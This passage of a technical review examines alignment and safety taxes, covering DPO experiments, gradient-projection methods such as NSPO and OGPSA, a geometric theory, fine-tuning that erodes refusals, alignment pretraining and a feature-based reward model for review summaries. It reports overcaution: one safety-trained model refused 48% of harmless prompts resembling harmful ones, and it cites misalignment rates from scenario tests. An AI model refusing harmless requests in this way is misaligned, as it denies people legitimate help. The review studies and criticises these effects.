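Preventing displacement does not by itself prevent an alignment tax. In Yuan's experiment, preferred answers were about as probable after training as before, but the score on one task still fell by 30 points.

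Yuan started with a Qwen3.5-4B model fine-tuned on 862 examples about company filings with the US financial regulator, then trained it on 549 preference pairs from the same domain. In 378 pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, both answers called a software tool with the same inputs, but the rejected one named the wrong tool.

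The three test tasks had 160 questions each. The first was to extract a ticker symbol, section and filing date, the second was to write a tool call in JSON (a structured text format), and the third was to route queries to one of five labels. Only the JSON task resembled anything in the preference data.

Yuan used an equivalence test, which counts an ability as preserved only if the data rule out a large change. A conventional significance test can miss a real loss if the study is small or noisy. Yuan set the limit at 5 points in either direction before six of the eight training runs. To pass, a task needed the 90% confidence interval for its change to lie within those limits, both across runs and across questions. The changes in at least seven of the individual runs also had to fall within them.

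| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed. The JSON task narrowly failed because one interval extends to −5.31. Its loss is probably small but could exceed the limit. Routing fell far outside the limits in every run, with final accuracy ranging from 49% to 77%.

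Preference pairs about company filings therefore did not protect routing, another task about company filings. Lack of coverage can't be the whole explanation, since the pairs contained no extraction examples either. Yuan suggests that format matters, because most pairs rewarded long prose and routing requires a bare label. Another possible explanation is that the model had seen material related to extraction, since at least half of the extraction questions shared a company and section with the source of some preference pair. Routing also depends on five labels specific to this system, which appeared in only 130 of the SFT examples, and a skill learned from so few examples may be easy to disrupt. Three tasks are too few to decide between these explanations.

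The JSON results suggest that even preference pairs that cover a task directly can protect only part of it. The tool-calling pairs contrasted only the names of the tools. Across the eight runs, the policies got 45 answers wrong that the SFT model had got right. Only 7 of these had the wrong tool, while 35 had the wrong ticker symbol.

The study covers one small model, mostly synthetic text and a form of LoRA that trained 0.034% of the parameters. Two of the eight runs repeated pilot experiments whose results Yuan had already seen, but excluding those two runs changes the losses only slightly, to 0.2, 3.3 and 32.5 points. No independent timestamp confirms the dates on the analysis plan.

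### Suppressing the rejected answers

Yuan's version of DPO uses the average change in log-probability per token, which removes the part of the margin that comes from answer length. It also adds an SFT term that trains the policy on the preferred answers. With β at 0.5, the margin is half the difference between the average changes for the preferred and rejected answers. By the end of training, the average log-probability per token had risen by 0.05 for the preferred answers and fallen by 14.2 for the rejected ones, for a margin of about 7.1. The preferred answers contributed at most 4% of the margin at any checkpoint.

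This is partly because a log-probability cannot exceed zero but has no lower limit. If a preferred answer's tokens have a typical probability of 60%, they can gain at most 0.51 each on the log scale, while the rejected answer's tokens can keep falling. A fall of 14 on that scale makes each token about 1.2 million times less probable on average. The SFT term adds to the effect by keeping the preferred answers from falling along with the rejected ones.

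The rejected answers were also easy to recognise. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote both the analyses and the degraded versions, so the policy could increase the margin by learning the signs of a degraded answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that when all the pairs came from the same two generator models, the margin grew without a matching improvement in the policy. In Yuan's study, the margin was almost as large on held-out pairs as on training pairs, but the held-out pairs contained the same signs.

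A large margin is therefore weak evidence of a good policy. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B at 13 values of β and found that larger margins went with worse scores on logic questions, with a correlation of −0.91. But the test had only three logic questions, and the correlation for Mistral-7B was +0.27, so the relationship is not general. In Yuan's runs, the damage also did not grow steadily with the margin. Average routing accuracy fell to 58.7% by the time the margin reached 3, then recovered to 63.6% as the margin more than doubled.

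These results don't prove that suppressing the rejected answers caused the routing loss, because the SFT term and the push on the preferred answers changed the same parameters, and Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term. The margin also depends on numerical precision. It was about 7 with weights compressed to 4 bits, as in training, and about 3 with uncompressed weights.

### A collapse caused by the scoring

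Under strict scoring, extraction accuracy also seemed to fall sharply when the margin reached 3, to 0.616, but it was 0.988 under lenient scoring. In the pilot run where Yuan discovered the problem, 69 of the 72 apparent errors differed from the correct answer only in form, such as "1" for "Item 1". Yuan settled on the lenient rule before the main runs, so it is less likely to have been chosen to improve the results.

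*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a similar false alarm. A strict program could not read 13.2% of a model's answers after DPO and 2.8% before it, while a more flexible program failed on 0.5% and 0.2%. The model had started to begin its answers with a different but equivalent phrase.

Strict scores still matter to a business whose software accepts only "Item 1", but they don't show whether the model can find the right section. A more lenient scorer would not have restored the routing score. Invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", made up about 20% of routing answers when the margin reached 3 and 11% at the end. Valid but wrong labels became steadily more common and reached 26% of answers by the end, so in most of the final errors, the policy had put the query in the wrong category.

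## Safety training: separating safety updates from general abilities

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken its other abilities, a loss many researchers call the safety tax. This loss can be large in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Several recent methods try to avoid it by changing each training update so that the model becomes safer without its parameters moving in directions that other abilities depend on.

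### The safety tax in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests two datasets for fine-tuning s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. DirectRefusal gives every question a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. The reasoning score in the table is the average accuracy on AIME24 and MATH500 (mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

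| Model | Reasoning | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal made it safer than it had been before reasoning training, but also less accurate at reasoning than it had been then.

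Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second, but their results varied between models. After training on SafeChain, another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, scored 8 points lower on GPQA and was no safer, with its harmful score going from 29.5 to 30.5. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its harmful score fell by 8.6. The researchers suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data.

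DirectRefusal also teaches a model to think briefly, and neither dataset included ordinary reasoning tasks. The model may have learned to stop thinking early, which would suppress its reasoning ability rather than erase it. All the training was SFT, so the experiment does not measure a loss from preference tuning.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a later study found a better trade-off using safety data with shorter reasoning, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the damage from DirectRefusal. Other researchers have since tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

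More recent methods also seem to have a smaller tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing kinds of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The model's average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to between 60.0 and 63.5, depending on the method.

### When gradients conflict

The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on some general task. A safety step of size η then changes the general loss by about

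$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\langle g_c, g_s\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If the dot product is negative, the gradients conflict and the safety step makes the model worse at the general task. If it is positive, the same step improves both.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with g_c = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4). At η = 0.1, the safety step is (0.3, −0.4), which lowers the safety loss by about 2.5 and raises the general loss by about 0.3. Setting the first component to zero changes the step to (0, −0.4), which lowers the safety loss by about 1.6 and, to a first approximation, leaves the general loss unchanged.

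Projection methods do this deletion in models with billions of parameters. A KL penalty, in contrast, resists any change in the policy's answers, including from complying to refusing.

### Null-space constrained policy optimization

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect general abilities by keeping each layer's response to ordinary text the same. Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. A matrix W turns an input vector k into an output Wk. If K is a matrix whose columns are the inputs that W receives on general text, then any change Δ that satisfies ΔK = 0 leaves those outputs alone:

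$$(W+\Delta)K = WK$$

The method, NSPO, finds such changes as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks, and record the inputs K to each weight matrix.
2. Compute KKᵀ, which is much smaller than K, and find its eigenvectors. Those with large eigenvalues are directions that general text uses heavily.
3. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.0005, and put the rest in a matrix Û.
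4. At each training step, multiply the safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which removes everything that would affect the discarded directions.

Niu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. A safety classifier supplied the reward. They removed the KL penalty because it pulls the policy back toward a less safe reference model.

The table compares NSPO with DPO on safety preferences. The first two rows give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The last row gives the mean score on seven capability benchmarks.

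| Measure | Llama-3-8B: before | DPO | NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B: before | DPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 18.3 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| Capability mean | 43.6 | 38.9 | 43.0 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 59.1 |

On Llama, NSPO cut the mean tax from 4.7 points to 0.6. On Qwen, there was little to cut, since DPO had cost only 0.4 points and had not made the model much safer either. The largest single loss under NSPO was on AlpacaEval, where Llama fell from 96.2 to 93.2. (The paper's text puts the largest drop at 2.67%, which doesn't match its table.)

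An ablation supports dropping the KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Restoring the penalty protected those abilities but made the models much less safe. Only the projection did well on both safety and general abilities.

Increasing the sample of general text from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more capability but left the model less safe, because more general text leaves fewer directions free for safety updates. The mathematics examples came from GSM8K, which is also one of the benchmarks, so its score may overstate how well the method preserves capability. MMLU is a better check because the sample did not draw on it, and Llama lost only 0.2 points on that benchmark. None of the 14 benchmarks was chosen to count refusals of harmless requests.

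### Orthogonal gradient projection

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a method called OGPSA, which protects far fewer directions. It takes a small reference set for each ability, such as 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness, and computes the gradient of the model's loss on each set. It turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts from the safety gradient whatever lies along them:

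$$\tilde g_s = g_s - U(U^\top g_s)$$

With two reference sets, this removes at most two directions. The method recomputes U every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT, because the reference gradients change as the policy does.

The experiments used about 10,000 safety examples and compared the safety-tuned models with the instruction-tuned ones they started from. The results below are for SFT followed by DPO. The safety mean covers four benchmarks and the general mean covers six.

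| Model and measure | Before | SFT and DPO | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety mean | 62.7 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general mean | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety mean | 55.8 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general mean | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |

OGPSA cut the mean tax from 6.3 points to 1.4 on Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 on Qwen, with almost no change in mean safety. Llama still lost nearly 10 points on IFEval.

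The paper's headline result is that OGPSA raised the "average gain" on Llama from 19.74% to 32.98%. This figure is harder to interpret because it is the mean relative change over all ten benchmarks, including the four for safety. A rise from 15.8 to 45.8 on one safety test counts as a gain of 190%, and a rise from 1.9% to 3.3% correct on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, counts as 73%. A model could therefore have a large average gain despite a substantial alignment tax.

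Replay, which mixed in 10,000 general examples, kept Llama's general mean high but did worse than OGPSA on safety. With replay, Llama scored 75.7 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 94.5 with OGPSA. Replay also took longer. The reported times were 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT, 2 hours 56 minutes for OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes for replay.

The choice of reference data matters here too. After DPO, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA with a helpfulness gradient alone and 3.2% with a truthfulness gradient alone, close to its original 3.3%. A developer therefore has to know in advance which abilities to protect. Averaging two models' weights doesn't require this, but it also undoes some of the new training.

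### Projecting only when there is a conflict

OGPSA removes the shared component even when it would have helped the general task. Sun and colleagues instead leave the safety gradient alone unless its dot product with the reasoning gradient is negative:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

Here g_r comes from mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks that the policy trains on at the same time. This is the smallest correction that removes the conflict.

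They say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score for general abilities fell by only 0.7 points. But the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Removing the projection lowered LiveCodeBench by 1.2 points and MATH-500 by 2.5 points, so most of the protection of general abilities may come from something else. The largest model they trained, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU.

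The larger drawback was an increase in refusals. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% and the trained one 48%. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22%, but the safety scores suggest that the main results use the version that refused 48%. The mathematics and coding tests would not reveal the increase in refusals, which a customer with an innocent question about poisons would notice.

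### Young's geometry of the tax

Young offers a theory of how much safety a developer can gain for a given loss of capability. Let v be the direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to safety, and c the direction in which some capability improves, both of length one. Training shifts the representations by a vector δ whose length is at most B, a budget that stands in for the KL penalty. The safety gain is ΔS = ⟨v, δ⟩ and the capability change is ΔC = ⟨c, δ⟩. If the angle between v and c is α, the most safety available for a given ΔC is

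$$\Delta S = \Delta C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}$$

Take B = 1 and α = 120°, so that cos α is −0.5 and sin α is about 0.87. With no change in capability, the safety gain is 0.87. Accepting a capability change of −0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the most the budget allows. The last half point of capability therefore buys only 0.13 of extra safety. Other angles give:

| Angle α | Safety gain with no capability change | Capability change at maximum safety | Tax rate |
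|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With a single capability, Young's tax rate τ equals cos² α. For any number of capabilities, the safety gain available without changing any of them is B√(1 − τ).

Young's description of the angles doesn't match the formula. Young treats 0° as the worst case, in which any safety gain lowers capability by almost as much. But at 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, and the worst case is 180°. The description would be right if c pointed toward lower capability, but Young defines c as the direction in which the capability score rises.

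Squaring also hides whether maximising safety raises or lowers a capability. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but capability rises in the first case and falls in the second. Young predicts that each capability will fall in proportion to its tax rate, which would be wrong for any capability less than 90° from safety. Measuring the angle itself would avoid this problem.

The paper contains no experiments. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions, that one small average shift can represent the effect of training on all inputs, and that the budget treats every direction alike. The first assumption has some support, since other researchers have found a direction that largely controls refusal. Young says that existing results such as NSPO's are consistent with the theory but does not claim them as evidence. Young also misdescribes one of these results,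 citing Huang and colleagues for the finding that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, although they tested only reasoning.

The theory predicts that the tax should shrink in wider models for abilities that overlap with safety only by accident, because unrelated directions have more room to be perpendicular. Young expects this for arithmetic and translation, but expects persuasive writing and chemistry to keep some tax at any size. InstructGPT's largest model lost more on translation than the smaller ones did, which counts against the prediction, though that training was not mainly about safety.

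### Whether the separation lasts

The gradient formula and Young's geometry both describe small changes. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that an update direction that is safe at the start of training may not stay safe. They study the reverse problem, where fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as mathematics erodes a model's refusals, but their analysis would apply equally to safety training that erodes mathematical ability.

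A two-parameter example shows the mechanism. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, safety depends only on b, and the damage to safety is ½λb², where λ measures how sensitive safety is to b. At the starting point, a = b = 0, the gradient has no component along b, so the first step is harmless. But as training increases a, the gradient gains a component along b. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so the damage is about λt⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

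Springer and colleagues prove this fourth-power growth for early training and call the loss "structurally inevitable". It is inevitable only if their conditions hold, including that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward the sensitive directions. They did not measure that curvature because it would take too much computation.

Their experiments tested simpler parts of the theory on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The sensitivity of safety to weight changes was indeed concentrated in a few directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap between those directions and the weight change separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it did not clearly separate them with LoRA. These results link movement in the sensitive directions to a loss of safety, but do not show that curvature caused the movement.

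*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can break a model's safety even when no sample's gradient conflicts with safety, so gradient conflict is a sufficient cause but not a necessary one.

The OGPSA experiments give mixed evidence that protected directions become outdated during DPO. When the researchers never recomputed the directions, Qwen scored 1.5% on SimpleQA, no better than with ordinary DPO. Recomputing them every five steps raised the score to 3.4%. However, Qwen's MMLU score was highest without any recomputing.

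NSPO never updates its projection, yet its capability scores held up, possibly because its constraint holds beyond first order. If every layer's output on the sampled text stays the same, so does the next layer's input, and K remains valid for that text however long training lasts. This is exact only if the projection covers every trained parameter and the eigenvalues below the threshold are zero, and the argument doesn't cover text unlike the sample.

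### Putting alignment data into pretraining

Developers can also train for safety during pretraining, before there is a finished model whose abilities could be damaged. *Alignment Pretraining* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, including one for which about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. On questions with no matching synthetic documents, the rates were 6% and 40%.

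Models pretrained with the added documents were still less misaligned after identical SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, their misalignment rate was 9%, compared with 34% for models pretrained without the documents. The tuned models' average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks was 49% without the documents, 45% with them throughout pretraining, and 47% when the researchers added them only near the end.

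Scores on some benchmarks again fell by much more than the average of 2 to 4 points. Adding the documents throughout training lowered ARC-Easy from 85% to 74% and PIQA from 66% to 55%. Adding them late did not hurt ARC-Easy but lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%. Each condition had only one model, since each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

This drop in general abilities is not directly comparable with the others because it is the difference between two models with different pretraining, not a loss from a reference model during tuning. The safety test also measures which action a model picks in a described scenario, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Adding the documents late is probably more practical because it works on an existing base model. A final stage with 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth of the amount used throughout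 pretraining, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after tuning, compared with 13.2% for the full treatment.

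## E-commerce review summaries: a reward model built from seven expert-chosen features

The remedies described so far change the preference data, the training updates or the finished weights. Nath and colleagues (2024), from IIT Bombay and the Indian online retailer Flipkart, changed the reward model instead. They wanted a policy that summarises product reviews well, without collecting tens of thousands of human preferences for that one task. Their reward model takes seven scores as input, one for each property that experts look for in a summary, rather than the summary's text. 940 preference pairs were enough to train it.

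The summaries improved, but most of the improvement in benchmark scores came from new training data. Learning how to combine the seven scores was little better than averaging them. Nath and colleagues also claim that the method avoids the alignment tax, by which they mean a loss in the reward model.

### Seven scores for each summary

The policy reads about ten reviews of a product and writes a short paragraph on what buyers think of it. The team built two datasets for this task. For the first, PromptOpinSumm, the open model Mistral-7B wrote about nine summaries per product at three levels of quality: good, slightly bad and very bad. One very bad summary of a laptop cover reported only the complaints. The second, OpinPref, contains the 940 pairs of summaries. Three researchers who had published on opinion summarisation marked the better summary in each pair.

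The team chose the seven features after long discussions with experts. Mistral-7B, with its weights frozen, scores a summary from 0 to 5 on each feature, using separate instructions for each. A high score is always good, so a 5 for hallucination means the summary invents nothing. The last two columns give the average scores in OpinPref.

| Feature | What earns a high score | Preferred | Rejected |
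|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | mentions every aspect of the product that reviewers discuss | 3.69 | 2.84 |
| Opinion faithfulness | reports each opinion correctly | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Opinion coverage | includes all the opinions in the reviews | 3.92 | 3.22 |
| Relevance | stays on the product | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Conciseness | is complete, with nothing to cut | 4.05 | 3.44 |
| Hallucination | contains only what the reviews support | 3.99 | 2.79 |
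| Language correctness | is grammatical | 4.50 | 3.32 |

Preferred summaries scored higher on all seven features, by 0.93 points on average. A plain average of the scores therefore separates good summaries from bad ones fairly well, so a learned combination has little room to do better.

### From scores to a reward

A small feed-forward network φ turns the seven scores into one number. If f(R, s) is the list of scores for a summary s of the reviews R, the training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one:

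$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\varphi(f(R,s_w)) - \varphi(f(R,s_l))\big)\big]$$

where s_w is the preferred summary and s_l the rejected one. The equation printed in the paper appears to have the two the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would train the network to favour rejected summaries, and the results make clear that this did not happen.

In an invented example, summary A of some headphones is fluent and complete but says they are waterproof, which no reviewer mentioned. Summary B is clumsier but contains few invented details. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the network is a weighted sum.

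| Feature | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Opinion faithfulness | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Opinion coverage | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Conciseness | 0.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Language correctness | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Plain average | | 3.71 | 3.57 |
| Weighted sum | | 4.2 | 5.2 |

A has the higher plain average, but B's weighted sum is higher by 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose B. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the annotator chose B and 1.31 if the annotator chose A. In the second case, training would reduce the loss by raising A's reward.

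### Training on a fixed store of summaries

The policy is BART-Large, a 2020 model with about 0.4 billion parameters. Nath and colleagues picked it because it matched the size of earlier systems. Models with 7 billion parameters already summarised reviews well, so the team could not have attributed any improvement in them to the new reward.

Ordinary RLHF scores new summaries during training. Here that would have required seven calls to Mistral-7B per summary, more than the team's compute allowed, so they scored the PromptOpinSumm summaries in advance. Each training step takes a set of reviews, a stored summary and its seven scores, and computes the reward. PPO then adjusts the probability that BART-Large assigns to that summary, with a KL penalty against the SFT model. The stored summaries include bad ones as well as good ones, so the policy can learn what to avoid.

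This shortcut makes the method more like DPO than like InstructGPT's training, since the policy learns only from text that another model wrote. A policy trained on its own summaries might learn odd wording that earns high scores from Mistral-7B without being any good. Training only on stored summaries keeps the policy from exploring new wording, which protects the reward model but leaves untested whether the seven-feature reward would hold up without that protection. Nath and colleagues list the shortcut as a limitation imposed by their computing budget.

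### Why few features need few labels

A standard reward model is a full language model with a scoring layer on top. It has to learn from preference pairs alone which of the many differences between two texts made someone prefer one of them. Experts have already answered most of that question for the seven-feature network by choosing its features, so it only has to learn how much each one counts.

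Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the theory for a simpler case, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If θ* is the list of true weights and θ̂ the estimate from n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

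C is a constant, and the subscript Σ means that an error counts only to the extent that it affects comparisons like those in the data. Ignoring the log term, a reward with 700 features needs 100 times as many pairs as one with seven features to get the same guarantee, or 94,000 instead of 940.

The result doesn't apply directly to Nath and colleagues' network, which is not a weighted sum. It also assumes that the features capture everything people care about. If buyers wanted summaries to mention how many reviewers held each opinion, a reward model with no such feature could not learn that from any number of extra pairs. An accurate reward is also not always enough. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer does badly however many comparisons there are, because the data barely cover some answers. They address this by discounting poorly covered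 answers. Training only on stored summaries may have helped in a similar way.

Nath and colleagues report in their abstract that their method needs 21 times fewer preference annotations. They got this figure by comparing their 940 pairs with the smallest public preference dataset, which has about 20,000. They did not train an ordinary RLHF baseline, on the grounds that it requires a great deal of preference data. So the study shows that 940 pairs were enough for this reward model, but not that a standard one would have failed with 940 or needed 20,000. The annotation count also leaves out the time experts spent choosing features and writing scoring instructions.

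An earlier experiment made the missing comparison for general assistants. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score answers on 13 features, such as factuality and readability. They added answer length as a fourteenth feature and combined all 14 using logistic regression. They also built a standard reward model from Flan-T5-XL, the 3-billion-parameter model that did the scoring in one version of their method, and trained both reward models on the same data.

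To measure consistency, the researchers trained each kind of reward model twice, on separate halves of the data, and compared the two copies. The feature-based copies gave stable results starting at about 500 pairs. The standard copies disagreed much more, especially with little data. This is the best evidence that a few hundred pairs can be enough when the features are fixed, although two copies can agree with each other and still be wrong.

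Go and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and had Claude 2 compare that answer with a random one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Claude 2 preferred the feature-based model's pick 74% of the time and the standard model's pick 59% of the time. On questions from online forums, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment involved no policy training, so it provides no evidence about a policy's alignment tax.

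A reward model can also combine features with the text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added hand-built features to a text-based reward model for Anthropic's data and raised its ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a random preferred answer above a random rejected one. No feature came close to producing that gain alone.

### Where the benchmark gain came from

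Siledar, Rangaraju and colleagues (2024) introduced the main test set, Amazon-R, in *Product Description and QA Assisted Self-Supervised Opinion Summarization*. They had ChatGPT write three reference summaries for each of 32 Amazon products, using eight reviews per product. They made similar sets from the Flipkart and Oposum+ benchmarks. Nath and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference in the same order. In the table, "plain average" is a policy trained by PPO with the mean of the seven scores as its reward.

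| Training | Amazon-R | Flipkart-R | Oposum-R | Flipkart | Oposum+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 14.69 | 16.59 | 15.92 | 16.05 | 22.03 |
| DPO | 15.03 | 18.62 | 18.55 | 15.55 | 16.50 |
| SFT | 18.07 | 22.56 | 20.35 | 15.37 | 16.90 |
| PPO, plain average | 18.81 | 22.74 | 21.74 | 16.20 | 16.99 |
| PPO, learned reward | 19.23 | 23.30 | 22.02 | 15.71 | 17.46 |

On Amazon-R, the model trained with the learned reward scored 4.54 points higher than the best earlier system. SFT on the new summaries, with no reward model, accounted for 3.38 of those points, or about three quarters. Reinforcement learning with a plain average of the features as the reward added 0.74, and learning how to combine the features added another 0.42. SFT accounted for 89% of the gain on Flipkart-R and 73% on Oposum-R.

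Part of that large first step probably reflects writing style. The earlier system, MEDOS, learned from real reviews that stood in for summaries, so it writes in the first person, like a customer. ChatGPT's references describe what "users" think, as do the Mistral-written summaries used to train BART-Large. A system can therefore gain ROUGE points on these sets by writing in a chatbot's style. For comparison, Siledar and colleagues report that a randomly chosen review scores 12.55 on Amazon-R, only 2.14 points below MEDOS.

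An untuned 7-billion-parameter chat model, Llama 2, also did well on this kind of test. Given product descriptions and customer questions as well as reviews, it scored 20.27 on a companion to Amazon-R, where MEDOS scored 16.45. The companion uses different reference summaries, so the 20.27 can't be compared directly with Nath and colleagues' 19.23, but even in 2024 a retailer choosing a system would have wanted a direct comparison.

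DPO did worse than SFT on all but one of the test sets in the table, and length is a likely reason. In OpinPref the preferred summaries average 85 words and the rejected ones 67. DPO can widen its margin by favouring longer summaries, and its own summaries of the Amazon products averaged 139 words, against 81 after SFT. Longer summaries usually share a smaller proportion of their words with a reference. Length is not a direct input to the learned reward, and the policy trained with it wrote summaries averaging 82 words. An advantage of choosing the features in advance is that a pattern in the labels cannot influence the reward unless one of the scores reflects it.

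### Benchmarks where the method did not win

The learned reward scored below older systems on the original benchmarks, by 4.57 points on Oposum+ and by a third of a point on Flipkart, where it also scored below the plain average. On the original Amazon set it trailed on BERTScore (87.98 against 88.78), which compares meanings using a language model's word representations. Nath and colleagues argue that the reference summaries in these benchmarks are poor because Amazon's read like first-person reviews, Oposum+'s consist of sentences copied from reviews, and Flipkart's are lists of pros and cons joined together. These objections are fair, but ChatGPT's references are biased too, in favour of the new models.

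In an earlier version of the paper, Nath and colleagues reported that their models did not beat existing ones on ROUGE, and they drew no conclusions from that measure. That version also had no DPO baseline. The revised version adds DPO and the test sets with references written by ChatGPT, and its headline gain of about 4 ROUGE-L points comes from those test sets.

The policy trained with the learned reward also scored 0.21 points lower on Oposum-R than a policy whose reward model was trained on machine-made preferences instead of the 940 human pairs. On Flipkart-R, it scored 0.33 points higher. Differences this small are weak evidence in either direction, and the paper's significance tests compare the new models only with an older system.

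### What people and GPT-4 preferred

Human judgments are more favourable to the method. Three researchers who had not labelled the training pairs ranked anonymised summaries of the Amazon products, and so did GPT-4. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the learned-reward policy won and lost. Most of the rest were ties.

| Compared with | People: won | Lost | GPT-4: won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
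| OP-SUM-GEN, an earlier system | 68 | 25 | 93 | 6 |
| SFT | 56 | 28 | 62 | 25 |
| PPO, plain average | 46 | 31 | 46 | 44 |
| PPO, machine-made preferences | 56 | 28 | 50 | 44 |
| The benchmark's own references | 59 | 28 | 90 | 9 |

The researchers agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Against OP-SUM-GEN, the SFT model won 38% of the human comparisons and lost 31%. The plain-average policy won 56% and lost 25%, and the policy trained with the learned reward won 68% and lost 25%. Most of the gain in human preference therefore came from training on the seven features, whereas most of the gain in ROUGE came from the new data. This is presumably because people notice an invented fact even when it barely changes the word overlap that ROUGE measures.

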